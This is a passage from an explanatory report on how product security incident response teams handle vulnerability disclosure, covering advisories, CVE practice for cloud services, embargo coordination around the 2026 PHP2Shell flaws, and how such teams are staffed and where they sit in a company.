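| Acknowledgement | Gives credit to the finder | The researcher's name, with the researcher's consent |
| References | Lead to further information | The library maintainers' notice and the CVE entries |
| Revision history | Shows what has changed since publication | 1.0: first published. 1.1, two weeks later: update for the frame |

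The template has no separate fields for severity or for what customers should do. The company adds both because most readers will look for them first. An urgent notice can put the instruction in its title, as Microsoft did with *Patch now* (October 2026), its customer guidance on PHP2Shell, Brotli and eMudhra.

The template also covers only supported products, so a PSIRT that followed it literally would leave out the frame, the only product attackers have reached. The company adds an entry for the frame, with instructions for turning off email. Two weeks later it publishes the update, announces that it will be the last, and recommends that owners who can't install it keep the frame offline.

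A person can easily read one advisory, but a large customer may receive hundreds a month. FIRST therefore suggests also publishing a version in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard machine-readable format. The customer's software can then compare the affected versions with a list of the customer's systems. Microsoft announced in November 2024 that it would publish CSAF files, according to its *Security Update Guide*.

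### Release notes, smaller notices and staff briefings

Release notes describe what has changed in a new version of a product. FIRST recommends that they include the CVE number of each vulnerability fixed and explain how the vendor addressed it. An administrator deciding whether to install the new version can then see that it contains a security fix as well as new features.

For less severe flaws, FIRST suggests knowledge-base articles, which are short pages on a vendor's support site. Vendors can also use them to explain why they rejected a report. For instance, an article on the gallery's privacy setting would help customers who have made an album public by mistake, and the PSIRT might receive fewer reports.

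Before an advisory comes out, the vendor should brief the employees who talk to customers. FIRST recommends a confidential notice with questions and approved answers. Frame owners will call the support desk on Thursday morning, and whoever answers needs to know where the email setting is. Preparing staff for those calls is a more useful reason for the notice than what FIRST calls "controlling the message". Sales staff need less detail, because FIRST advises them to pass security questions to the PSIRT or to support. Each additional person briefed makes a leak more likely, so it makes sense to send the notice shortly before publication.

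A vendor can publish the advisory together with the remedy or afterwards, for example when it delivers the remedy in stages. FIRST also allows vendors to tell some customers early, such as partners or critical organisations. A hospital or power company may need the extra time, but everyone else is at greater risk if the information leaks.

### The sample rule on when to disclose

The maturity document contains a template for a company's security policy. One of FIRST's sample rules, which each company is free to replace with its own, is that the company will disclose vulnerabilities "only when a remediation is available and customer action is required".

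The rule is defensible because announcing a flaw without a remedy can help attackers more than customers. A notice about a flaw that customers can do nothing about also takes up their time and may make them pay less attention to the next notice.

Read strictly, though, the rule would let the company in the example announce only the flaw in the editor. The frame had no update when the attacks began, and the gallery's users had nothing to install. A looser reading would also cover the frame, because FIRST defines a remedy to include changes that only reduce a risk, and switching off email reduces this one. The rule would be clearer if it mentioned workarounds and made an exception for flaws that attackers are already using.

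Manufacturers that sell products in the European Union must report a vulnerability in those products once they learn that attackers are exploiting it, even if there is no remedy yet. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required this since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Once there is a fix or a workaround, they have 14 days to send a final report. The reports go through a single online platform to a national CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, and the CSIRT can do so if the manufacturer is too slow. The framework's emergency process has no deadlines and no report to a public authority, so the Act adds both, along with a legal duty to warn users. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the reporting duty also applies to products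 already on the market, and *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, says it continues after support ends. If the company sold its frame in the EU, it would have to send the early warning by Thursday and the notification by Saturday. The Act is less help with hosted services, because software that people only access remotely does not count as a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

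### Flaws in hosted services

A hosted service, like the gallery, runs on the vendor's computers. The vendor can fix it for everyone at once, so customers usually have nothing to install. Under FIRST's sample rule, they would therefore never hear about the flaw.

Some customers would still want to know about the flaw. The gallery may have been vulnerable for years before the report, and it was vulnerable again from Friday until the engineers corrected their incomplete fix. A photographer who stores clients' private pictures there might want to know whether anyone had copied them, and might have to tell the clients. A business choosing between two galleries might want to know how often each has had a serious flaw. Keeping quiet also protects customers less than it does with installed software, because no vulnerable copies remain once the vendor has fixed its servers.

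The framework goes a little further than the sample rule. FIRST says a vendor could need to issue an advisory, for example, to tell customers that it has fixed a hosted system after a breach. This would cover a gallery that someone had broken into, but not necessarily one that was only vulnerable.

Cloud companies used to follow much the same practice as the sample rule. They generally disclosed flaws in their services only if customers had to act, as Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes. Microsoft preferred to contact affected customers directly. Gupta (2022) explained in *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* that the company kept these notices as targeted as possible so that customers had time to act before the flaw became widely known. Microsoft's Azure cloud still sends direct messages to the customer's administrators, in most cases listing the specific resources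 that need attention, according to Microsoft's *Understanding Service Health communications for Azure vulnerabilities*. These messages are probably better than a public advisory for a customer who has to act, but they give outsiders no record of a provider's past flaws.

In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not need to do anything. It cited new rules, which say that the organisations that assign the numbers should disclose and number a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm, or if other parties need to act or assess their risk. Microsoft stressed the "or" because it means a dangerous flaw qualifies even when the vendor has already fixed it.

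Microsoft acknowledged that some customers would not want to spend time on these entries, so it added a column to its list of updates that shows whether customers need to act. When they don't, it also tags the CVE entries "exclusively-hosted-service". Customers can therefore filter out the extra notices, which largely answers the objection that such notices distract people.

Google Cloud has adopted a similar policy with the same tag, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. In July 2026, for example, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced a critical flaw that could have let an attacker take over another customer's repositories in BigQuery and two other services. Google had already dealt with the flaw when it published a CVE number and told customers they did not need to act.

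Under the policy, Microsoft now discloses many serious flaws. On 17 September 2026 it published 18 fixed vulnerabilities in Azure, Copilot and other cloud services, seven of them with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 (三村, *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正*, 2026). Customers did not have to install anything, and under FIRST's sample rule Microsoft would not have announced any of the 18. One flaw that scored 10.0 that month was in Azure AI Foundry, and nobody had observed attackers using it (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation*, 2026).

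Disclosure matters more when attackers have already exploited the flaw. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had fixed such a flaw in its website for business partners. Microsoft published the advisory for transparency only and told customers that they did not need to act, but a partner company that read it could still check its own account for signs of misuse.

Sometimes one flaw affects both hosted and installed copies of the same software. In November 2025, Google Cloud announced a flaw in Looker, its data analysis product. It had already fixed the copies it hosted, but customers who ran Looker on their own servers had to act themselves. A single advisory with separate instructions for each group works well in such cases, and the company in the example does this for its gallery and editor.

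These policies still leave gaps, because the CVE rule is a recommendation and Microsoft and Google have promised CVE numbers only for flaws they consider critical. Less severe flaws may be announced without one. In September 2025, for instance, Google Cloud announced that it had fixed several flaws in Looker Studio that allowed unauthorised access to data. It rated them High but listed no CVE number, so a customer who searched only the CVE list would not have found them.

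## How does the team work with finders, suppliers, customers and colleagues?

In the invented image library example, the company depended on people it had no authority over. The researcher could have published the flaw at any time, the library's volunteer maintainers could have released their fix early, and the owners of the frame had to install the update themselves. Service Area 1 of the framework covers relations with such people in general, and Services 5.1 and 5.2 cover how they agree on what to do about a particular flaw.

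### The four groups

FIRST divides the people a PSIRT deals with into finders, peers and partners, internal teams, and users of the products.

An academic finder may want a publication, a professional may want money, and a hobbyist may want the respect of other hobbyists. The PSIRT wants all of them to report early and in detail. FIRST advises teams to approach finders before they have anything to report, for example by meeting them at conferences, offering private contracts to well-qualified ones or sponsoring academic research. A finder who has had a bad experience with a company may not warn it next time.

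Peers and partners include suppliers, coordinators and the PSIRTs of other vendors. The PSIRT needs suppliers to fix their components quickly, and ideally has a contract that covers this. It is hard to sign a contract with volunteers on an open-source project, but the company can join the project and contribute expertise. FIRST also recommends getting to know the large security firms that investigate break-ins, because they may have evidence of attacks that the vendor has never seen.

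Inside the company, executives give the PSIRT its authority and want information from it for business decisions. Developers write the fixes, and support staff answer customers' calls. The PSIRT also helps write and enforce the company's secure development lifecycle, the series of security checks that each product goes through, and can point out mistakes that recur in older products.

Users want to know whether a flaw affects them, what they can do about it and how long the company will support their product. Some users are CSIRTs, which may need notices in a particular format. The PSIRT needs users to install updates, and FIRST adds that users represent "current and future revenue opportunities".

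FIRST recommends making a matrix of stakeholders against products and versions, and finding out how each group prefers to communicate. The company in the example might have made this matrix.

| Group | Web gallery | Desktop editor | Picture frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finders | The researcher, by encrypted email | The researcher, by encrypted email | The researcher, by encrypted email |
| Peers and partners | Library volunteers, by private mailing list | Library volunteers, by private mailing list | Library volunteers, by private mailing list |
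| Internal teams | Server engineers, by chat | Developers, through the ticket system | Product manager, by phone; no developers |
| Users | Account holders, by email | The newspaper with version 4, through its account manager; others, through the update notice | Owners, with no known addresses |

Before any attack, the company would have seen from the last column that it had no developers for the frame and no direct way to warn the frame's owners.

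### Private channels and status updates

People need a private channel for both reporting and discussing an unfixed flaw. FIRST suggests encrypted email, web portals, private mailing lists or non-electronic communication. Private channels can also protect finders who want to stay anonymous. FIRST also calls for a rule on when to delete the information.

In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Moussouris recalls in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that Kaminsky described it by phone to Paul Vixie, who went quiet and then asked him never to mention it on an unencrypted line again.

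Finders also want to know what is happening to their reports. FIRST recommends giving them access to a tracking system where appropriate, limited to what they need. It also calls for regular updates but doesn't specify how often. Even a message that nothing has changed is useful, because a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the fix is slow or the report is being ignored.

### Credit, gifts and bounties

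FIRST calls written credit "the single most effective and inexpensive tool" for rewarding finders. Vendors traditionally give it in advisories, release notes and CVE entries. Finders can use it to show their expertise to employers and clients. FIRST offers no data to support ranking credit above other rewards. The ranking is plausible for a student who needs a reputation, but less so for someone who finds flaws for a living.

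A company can also send finders a thank-you note or merchandise, or rank them on a points board, which gives them something to brag about. Awarding points for severity would be better than counting reports, which could encourage people to send a lot of trivial ones.

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. FIRST doesn't suggest amounts, but wants companies to be open about their rewards and the rules for getting them. Some outside firms also pay finders for flaws and then report the flaws to the vendor, often with a deadline for the fix. A vendor that frequently hears from such a firm should have a direct relationship with it so that the two can agree on deadlines.

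### Agreeing on a date with one finder

Under the framework, when only one finder and one vendor are involved, the vendor acknowledges the report, sends regular updates, gives the finder the remedy to test, and credits the finder. In the example, the researcher found the mistake in the company's first fix by testing it.

The vendor and the finder also have to agree on when to publish. FIRST tells vendors to negotiate the date as soon as possible and to learn the finder's "intent, agenda, and stance" on vulnerabilities. For instance, a finder with a conference talk in six weeks will probably want the fix ready by then.

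The framework has no default disclosure deadline, and neither do FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), which call only for a "reasonable embargo period". Some finders set their own deadlines. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used products, has long given vendors 90 days. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

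A fixed deadline stops a vendor from delaying indefinitely, and it treats every vendor alike. But some fixes take longer than the deadline allows, and publishing on schedule then exposes users who have no update to install. A "reasonable" period can allow for slower fixes, but it gives a finder little basis for refusing when the vendor asks for another month. In the example, the company planned to release the editor update 29 days after the report, within a 30-day limit. The frame's update came out after 31 days and would have missed that limit.

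### Coordinating many vendors

The researcher told only the company about the flaw, although many other products could use the same library. FIRST considers this a common problem, because finders can't see who uses an open-source component. It advises a vendor that receives such a report to pass it to the component's maintainers or a coordinator.

The volunteers are upstream and have to supply a corrected library. The company and the other firms that use the library are downstream vendors, which have to put the correction into their products. A firm can be both upstream and downstream. If a camera maker shipped the company's editor with its cameras, the company would be upstream too and would have to warn the camera maker. FIRST suggests writing such duties into contracts. If a supplier is very slow to fix a flaw, the vendor may tell its own customers anyway, perhaps starting with those at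 greatest risk.

A coordinator is useful when there are too many vendors for one person to contact, or when a vendor doesn't answer. It can also give a technical opinion if the finder and vendor disagree. Suppose the volunteers ask CERT/CC to help. The framework's process for many vendors would then go as follows:

1. The volunteers acknowledge the company's report.
2. The volunteers and CERT/CC work out which other vendors use the library.
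3. CERT/CC sends those vendors the details privately.
4. The vendors and volunteers agree on when the corrected library will be ready and how to deliver it.
5. Each vendor checks that the correction works in its own products.
6. Everyone agrees on what to publish and when.

The embargo ends on the date in step 6. Anyone who publishes a fix earlier can reveal the flaw in other vendors' products. When attacks on the frame force the company to release its editor update 12 days early, it has to warn the volunteers and CERT/CC before the release, so that the other vendors can hurry their fixes too.

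Vendors can also announce that a fix is coming without describing the flaw. FIRST gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. On 28 April 2016 its developers announced that they would fix several severe flaws on 3 May, which gave users and downstream vendors five days to prepare. Such a notice can name the product and the worst possible damage but should leave out the type of flaw and any code changes.

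Even without a leak, coordination can fail because nobody recognises a vulnerability or checks which other products have it. In June 2015 OpenSSL's developers fixed a bug that they did not recognise as a vulnerability until May 2016. According to FIRST, downstream vendors that had installed the whole new version were safe for those 11 months, but vendors that copied only fixes with CVE numbers were still exposed. The httpoxy flaw was first found in 2001, but nobody checked how many similar products had it until someone found an exploit in use in 2016. The wide investigation that followed led to 14 CVE numbers.

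Embargoes also fail because somebody publishes early, by accident or on purpose. A finder may lose patience, a coordinator's deadline may run out, or attackers may start using the flaw. FIRST suggests that groups that share embargoed information could expel members who leak it.

### The PHP embargo of 2026

In October 2026 an embargo on two flaws in PHP, a programming language used for much of the web, broke down about a day before the fixes came out. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker without an account run code on a web server. In the more widely reported one, if PHP ran out of memory at the wrong moment, it could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The dates below come mainly from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) and from Moussouris.

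| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the memory problem; the security team can't agree on a fix |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the problem, and Calif reports that attackers could use it to run code |
| 24 August | The security firm Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The two CVE numbers start to circulate online; PHP moves its release forward by a day, and Calif posts a video of an attack by mistake |
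| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes copies of PHP with the fix |
| 21 October | PHP releases four fixed versions, with 14:00 UTC as the planned time |

PHP took 71 days from the first report in August to the release, which is well within 90 days but over the 60-day limit that Project Zero will introduce in February.

The argument afterwards was mostly about Chainguard, which had received the fix under embargo. Barnes (2026) set out both sides in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that a researcher had mentioned on 16 October that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the flaw that night with an AI model and a basic prompt. By the evening of 20 October, Lorenc said, several security vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in use. He therefore released the fixed copies to everyone, including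 non-customers.

Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws. The two also disagree about whether Chainguard warned the others. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately, while Adermann says nobody communicated with the PHP team.

Some evidence supports Lorenc's view that attackers already knew. Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt came three days before the CVE numbers leaked. But a recorded attempt doesn't show that an attack succeeded, and the PHP security team knew of no working exploit in circulation when it released the fix.

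In its announcement on 20 October, the PHP team reserved the right to release early if details became public or if there was evidence of active exploitation, as Redmond reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026). Chainguard applied much the same test but made the decision itself. This was probably a mistake, because close to 100 vendors were working to the agreed date and some were still preparing their updates. Chainguard's users gained about six hours, while everyone else faced a higher risk that attackers would work out the flaw from the published fix.

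FIRST's guidelines wouldn't have settled the argument. They call for an embargo unless there is "clear evidence" of disclosure or exploitation, but don't specify whether failed attempts count or who decides. A group could avoid this dispute by naming one person who can end the embargo and agreeing on what evidence that person needs.

A forum user outside the vendors also broke the embargo, and admitted to doing so without knowing about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The fix itself was incomplete, and PHP had to correct it in November along with other critical flaws, as Arghire reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

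### Whether embargoes still work

The details of Kaminsky's DNS flaw stayed secret until 13 days after the vendors released their patches, when a security firm published them by accident. Moussouris, who helped coordinate that embargo, argues that the research community is now too large for polite requests for silence to work. Each new finder is another person who can leak the details. AI makes this worse, because it helps more people find the same flaw, and a small hint can be enough to find it.

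Open-source projects often develop fixes in public. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn these public clues into working exploits, so projects need to release fixes faster.

One response is to use embargoes less. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, now want people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, welcomes this because projects are "drowning in vulnerability reports" and could treat minor flaws like ordinary bugs. This approach depends on the finder judging the severity correctly before posting.

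Vendors still defend embargoes for severe flaws. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed can't replace a process based on people and trust. Red Hat has an interest in that process because it distributes other people's software and needs time to prepare its own updates. But its customers would also be worse off if the details came out before those updates were ready. Short embargoes for severe flaws and none for minor ones would suit both arguments fairly well.

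Shorter embargoes won't help if companies break them for publicity. Space Rogue complained in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (November 2026) that another company had published a blog post about a serious flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue works for Semgrep, a security firm that had kept to the embargo.

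### Whose interests the process serves

FIRST says openly that vendors benefit from good relations. It says that clear guidance to customers will increase "brand-loyalty" and that good relations with them will confirm or even increase revenue. The framework also lists "control of the disclosure" among the outcomes of several parts of the coordination process. Some of this is just a sales pitch to executives, because a PSIRT has to justify its budget to them. Much of the time, a vendor's pursuit of these benefits does no harm, because customers and vendors both want a fix before attackers learn of the flaw.

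Vendors' and finders' interests differ when a fix is expensive or a flaw is embarrassing. The vendor decides whether a report meets the bug bar, how severe the flaw is, when to release the fix and what the advisory says. It also decides whom to thank, and FIRST ties credit to finders' cooperation with the disclosure process. A finder's main leverage is the ability to publish, so the deadline matters a great deal to finders, and vendors would like to control it.

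FIRST's multi-party guidelines list reasons why finders publish before there is a fix. Several match finders' own complaints: the vendor doesn't reply, disputes that the report describes a vulnerability, or never fixes it, or the finder worries about legal trouble. The guidelines include these reasons even though most of the 21 contributors worked for vendors, five of them for Intel. Other reasons put the blame on finders, some of whom want fame or profit or don't care enough about users. The list has no figures, so it doesn't show which reasons are common. In a survey of about 400 researchers that the guidelines cite, 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% practised full public disclosure, so most finders seem willing to work with vendors.

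PHP's security team has answered the complaint about silence. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) tells finders still waiting after three weeks that a small group of volunteers and contractors reads every report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 CVE entries and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The workload is a good reason for a slow verdict but a weaker one for not telling finders that their reports are still in the queue.

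PHP also shows how a team can underrate a flaw without bad faith. In 2024 its developers suspected that someone could exploit the memory problem, but they found no way to do it and prioritised other bugs. They had several possible fixes, each with drawbacks, and the security team needed consensus to choose one. The PHP Foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure", and the team is moving towards majority decisions. A developer working for the foundation first noticed the problem, so distrust of outsiders can't explain the delay. An outside finder with the same suspicion and no working exploit would probably have fared no better.

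FIRST largely sides with finders on legal threats. It advises everyone to avoid legal action as far as possible and warns that legal pressure, "actual or perceived", often discourages useful research. A finder can fear a lawsuit that the vendor has never considered, so a vendor's good intentions don't help much if they stay private. FIRST lists safe harbour, usually a published promise not to sue finders who follow the vendor's rules, as an incentive alongside credit and bounties.

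## Who staffs the team, and where does it sit in the company?

The picture frame in the invented example got its update because two engineers outside the PSIRT dropped other work for two weeks. CERT/CC describes a PSIRT as both the vendor's contact point for outside reports and a central coordinator between the vendor's departments. A coordinator gets most things done by asking colleagues, so the company has to decide in advance who may ask and why they should agree.

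### What a company should settle first

FIRST calls these preparations operational foundations and starts with executive sponsorship. Whoever sets up the team should give executives a plan that explains the risks of vulnerabilities and the benefits of a PSIRT.

The team also needs a written mandate. In the maturity document, FIRST warns new teams that they will be asking people "to do things they have not normally done", or to put the PSIRT's work ahead of their own. A product manager with a launch in three weeks can reasonably refuse a request from a colleague of the same rank. If the chief executive has signed a mandate giving urgent security fixes priority, the manager has to take the objection to the chief executive. The mandate also remains useful after the executive who first supported the team has left.

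A charter describes the team's mission, responsibilities and services. Its scope needs care because, in the example, a charter limited to supported products would have left nobody responsible for checking the frame.

The budget should cover salaries and benefits, equipment, software licences, and training, including travel. The team needs somewhere to work, a way to receive reports, encrypted communication and a database of cases.

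FIRST suggests five policies, on handling vulnerabilities, protecting confidential information, scoring flaws, deadlines for fixes, and disclosure. It expects a new team to have only one or two of these and few written procedures, and accepts that the team's responses may be inconsistent at first. The team can write down its procedures as it works, and borrow good practices from the company's project managers, engineers and support staff. The policies on disclosure and deadlines are probably the best to start with, because people who find vulnerabilities will look for the disclosure policy and engineers will ask how long they have to fix a flaw.

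### The people and their training

FIRST lets each company choose its own job titles and says employees, contractors or outside vendors can fill the roles. The example needed at least the five roles below.

| Role | Job | Work on the image flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Case manager | Follows each report to the end and keeps everyone informed | Answered the researcher and agreed on a release date with the library's volunteers |
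| Triage analyst | Decides whether a report meets the bug bar, and scores the flaw | Accepted the report and calculated three CVSS scores |
| Product engineer on call | Reproduces the flaw, finds the root cause and writes the fix | Made the gallery crash and added the size checks |
| Communications contact | Reviews advisories and answers journalists | Approved the advisory and the support desk's answers |
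| Legal contact | Checks contracts, liability and reporting duties | Found the newspaper's maintenance contract |

At five reports a month, one person could manage the cases and triage the reports. The other three people have different main jobs and need to know in advance that the PSIRT may call them.

For the ENISA study *PSIRT Expertise and Capabilities Development*, Biro, Marion and Rettel (2021) surveyed European teams about their skills and organisation. Seven of the 22 PSIRTs they approached responded, as did 22 of 39 national or sectoral CSIRTs. The responses came from 19 EU countries. The researchers also interviewed two of the PSIRTs.

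The PSIRTs wanted people with technical knowledge, especially of application security, who also understood the business and could talk to lawyers, developers and finders. One team said its members had to be able "to judge whether the response of the business side makes sense". That ability matters because a PSIRT that can't follow an engineer's explanation has to accept it. Biro and colleagues recommend mixing developers who have security training with security experts who have development training. A security expert with no experience of small devices might, for instance, recommend strong encryption for a product without the computing power to run it.

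Service Area 6 of FIRST's *PSIRT Services Framework v1.0* covers training for the PSIRT and everyone who helps it. PSIRT staff should learn about common attacks, cryptography, access control, the company's own products and any special rules for the industry, such as US privacy law for medical records. They also need practice in writing to finders and using the case database. The framework describes professional certificates as only a base, and staff have to keep their knowledge up to date through conferences, blogs and the trade press.

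Developers need to know how the PSIRT works and what information to leave behind when they move to another project. FIRST wants a record of each product's security architect, lead developer and lead tester, along with its components, its update process and any exceptions to the security rules. With such a record, the company in the example would have known whom to ask about the frame. Testers need to know which versions the company supports and how quickly they must test a fix.

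The framework also lists seven other groups to train:

- Executives may have to approve advisories and decide what to do in critical cases.
- Lawyers help write the policies and deal with reports that raise questions of liability.
- Government affairs staff deal with regulators.
- Marketing staff need to know what they can't claim about a product's security.
- Press officers answer questions about serious flaws.
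- Salespeople need to know what they may tell customers.
- Support staff have to recognise a vulnerability report when a customer sends one.

Including the PSIRT, developers and testers, there are ten groups to teach, which is a lot for a small team. Support staff and developers probably matter most, because support staff may be the first to see a report and developers have to fix the flaw.

After each incident, the PSIRT should use the root cause to improve the training. The company in the example could teach its developers to test every image library with malformed pictures.

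FIRST recommends a separate programme for general training in secure programming, though PSIRTs may help in companies without one. Microsoft's response centre itself provides security training for the company's engineers, according to the company's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025).

### Three ways to organise the work

Most companies organise their PSIRT in one of three ways, according to FIRST. In the distributed model, a small core team writes the rules, receives reports and publishes advisories, while representatives in the product teams assess the flaws and get them fixed. In the centralised model, a larger PSIRT does nearly everything, including writing fixes to give to the product engineers. The hybrid model combines features of both.

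The table draws on the text of the framework and on the comparison in an annex to FIRST's *PSIRT Services Framework v1.1*.

| | Distributed | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Who triages | Mainly representatives in product teams | The PSIRT |
| Who writes the fix | Product engineers | The PSIRT |
| Whom these people report to | Their own product managers | One or more executives responsible for product security |
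| Best suited to | Large companies with many different products | Small companies with a few similar products |
| Main advantage | Grows with the product range and spreads the cost | Keeps expertise and control in one place |
| Main problem | Product teams can put their own interests first | Costs a lot and copes badly with new kinds of product |

In the same annex, FIRST notes that even a centralised PSIRT needs the cooperation or approval of department heads for important decisions. For example, a PSIRT can write a fix for a thermostat, but someone else decides when the factory loads it onto new units.

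Suppose a company with 60 employees makes thermostats that all run the same software, and it receives about 40 reports a year. Two full-time PSIRT members know the software well enough to confirm most flaws and write the fixes, so a centralised team is a good fit. Then the company buys a maker of door locks, whose software is completely different. The two PSIRT members can spend months learning it, or they can ask the lock engineers to write their own fixes, which would turn the team into a hybrid.

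Suppose an industrial group sells 400 products, from water pumps to hospital scanners, through 40 divisions. If each product draws two reports a year, the group receives 800. No central team could know 400 products well, so the group's core team of six borrows an engineer from each division for one day a week. Together the 40 engineers do the work of eight full-time people, and the divisions pay for their time.

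The arrangement fails when a division wants its engineer for other work. The scanner division has a launch in March, so its engineer leaves a report untouched for six weeks. The core team can see the delay in its database but can't give the engineer orders. The core team needs a charter that sets a deadline for handling reports, and an executive who is told about every missed deadline.

One of the two PSIRTs that Biro and colleagues interviewed had much the same difficulty as the industrial group. Its company's products were too varied for its members to know them all well enough to take part in development. The PSIRT relied on a product security officer in each product team. The other PSIRT belonged to a larger security centre, which took part in development on its behalf.

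### How Microsoft and IBM do it

Microsoft's product security team is part of the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC). In 2019 Mechele Gruhn ran the 19-person group that received every vulnerability report about the company's products, coordinated the response and published the monthly updates, according to PortSwigger's *Mechele Gruhn provides a behind-the-scenes view into the Microsoft Security Response Center*. More than 100 people worked at the centre as a whole, which included a CSIRT as well as the PSIRT.

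A single large incident could involve over 600 people, more than 30 for each member of Gruhn's group, so most of them must have come from outside the centre. A company that counts only its PSIRT staff will therefore badly underestimate how much staff time it takes to handle serious flaws. Gruhn called the incident response team the "conductor of the symphony", and said that it appointed specific people to coordinate communications and practised with them beforehand.

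Microsoft still has a central team that relies on product engineers. This team handles thousands of reports a year and works with teams across the company to fix the flaws, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026). Microsoft expects AI to find many more vulnerabilities, so it is adding automation to check reports and help with fixes, while keeping human developers involved. If the automation speeds up triage more than fixing, product teams will have a longer queue of confirmed flaws, which a larger PSIRT won't shorten.

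The centre's place in the company has changed. In 2013 it seems to have belonged to Trustworthy Computing, a group responsible for security and privacy across Microsoft. On becoming head of the centre, Betz (2013) wrote in *Introduction* that the previous head had taken another post "still within Trustworthy Computing". A later head, Aanchal Gupta, was also vice president of Azure Security, according to The CyberWire's *Inside Microsoft's Security Response Center*. The centre's head was therefore also responsible for the security of one large product.

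In 2024 Microsoft named 13 deputy chief information security officers for its product groups. According to GeekWire, they report to the office of the company's chief information security officer, and senior leaders review security progress every week. The deputies aren't PSIRT staff, but their position avoids the main problem of the distributed model because they work close to the products without reporting to a product manager who might want to postpone a fix.

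IBM's *Security vulnerability management* also describes a central, global team that manages investigations for all of the company's products and websites and works out the response with the product teams. This looks like the distributed model or a hybrid close to it, as one would expect at a company with so many products. IBM says FIRST's framework influenced the process, which now also covers AI vulnerabilities. IBM's description leaves out the team's size and the executive it reports to, so a customer can't tell from it how much authority the team has.

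### Whom the team should report to

FIRST wants a PSIRT to have enough autonomy to take an "independent and objective position" on vulnerabilities and to report to an executive who confirms its authority, but doesn't specify which executive.

The framework also says that the needs of the business "drive and dictate" what the PSIRT must do, and that a properly set up PSIRT is not separate from product development. These statements are compatible if the team judges independently but works closely with everyone else. The PSIRT should be free to call a flaw critical even when the product manager disagrees. The business can then decide how much to spend on the fix, and a named executive should sign off on any delay.

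In practice, companies put the team in different places. Biro and colleagues found PSIRTs that reported to the chief technical officer, the chief information security officer, a product security officer, the manager of the CSIRT or another part of the business. Seven teams are too few to show which arrangement is most common, and the study didn't compare how well the arrangements worked. It also provides little evidence about the sectors in its title. Only five of the 62 PSIRTs the researchers identified in their desk research were in health or energy.

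Placing the PSIRT under engineering keeps it close to the people who write the fixes. A chief technical officer can move two engineers to an urgent flaw in an afternoon. But that executive usually also has to deliver new products on time, and may be tempted to call a flaw less severe than it is. If the PSIRT in the example had reported to the frame's product manager, that manager would have had to both decide whether the frame needed the two engineers and find them.

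A chief information security officer has less to lose from a late launch and already deals with attacks, but may neglect the PSIRT because the officer's main job is to protect the company's own networks. In one company that Biro and colleagues describe, the chief information security officer didn't know about the PSIRT, which had existed for some years. The officer may also have no power over product engineers.

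A PSIRT can sit in the quality department, which already tracks defects and in some industries can stop a shipment. This would suit a maker of medical devices or cars, but the department would need to hire people who understand attacks, because a product can pass every quality test and still be easy to break into.

Lawyers know about contracts and reporting duties, but they also have to protect the company from claims. A PSIRT under the legal department might publish less and take longer over each advisory, and finders would probably hesitate to report vulnerabilities to it. The PSIRT needs legal advice, but it is better for it to consult the legal department than to be part of it.

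For most companies, it is probably best for the PSIRT to report to a chief information security officer or product security officer who is responsible for products as well as networks and can take a dispute to the chief executive. In a small firm, it can report directly to the chief executive.

A team with plenty of authority can still make a bad decision. In 2016 Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, found a flaw in a product people used to sign on once for nearly everything they needed. Harris told ProPublica that he reported it to the MSRC, which decides which flaws Microsoft needs to address. The MSRC took no action, reasoning that attackers would need a foothold before they could use the flaw.

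Harris then warned some of the most sensitive customers himself and oversaw the fix for the New York Police Department. He left Microsoft in August 2020, frustrated that it had not acted. The SolarWinds attack became public within months. In that attack, Russian hackers used the flaw to take data from several US agencies, including the one that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, according to ProPublica.

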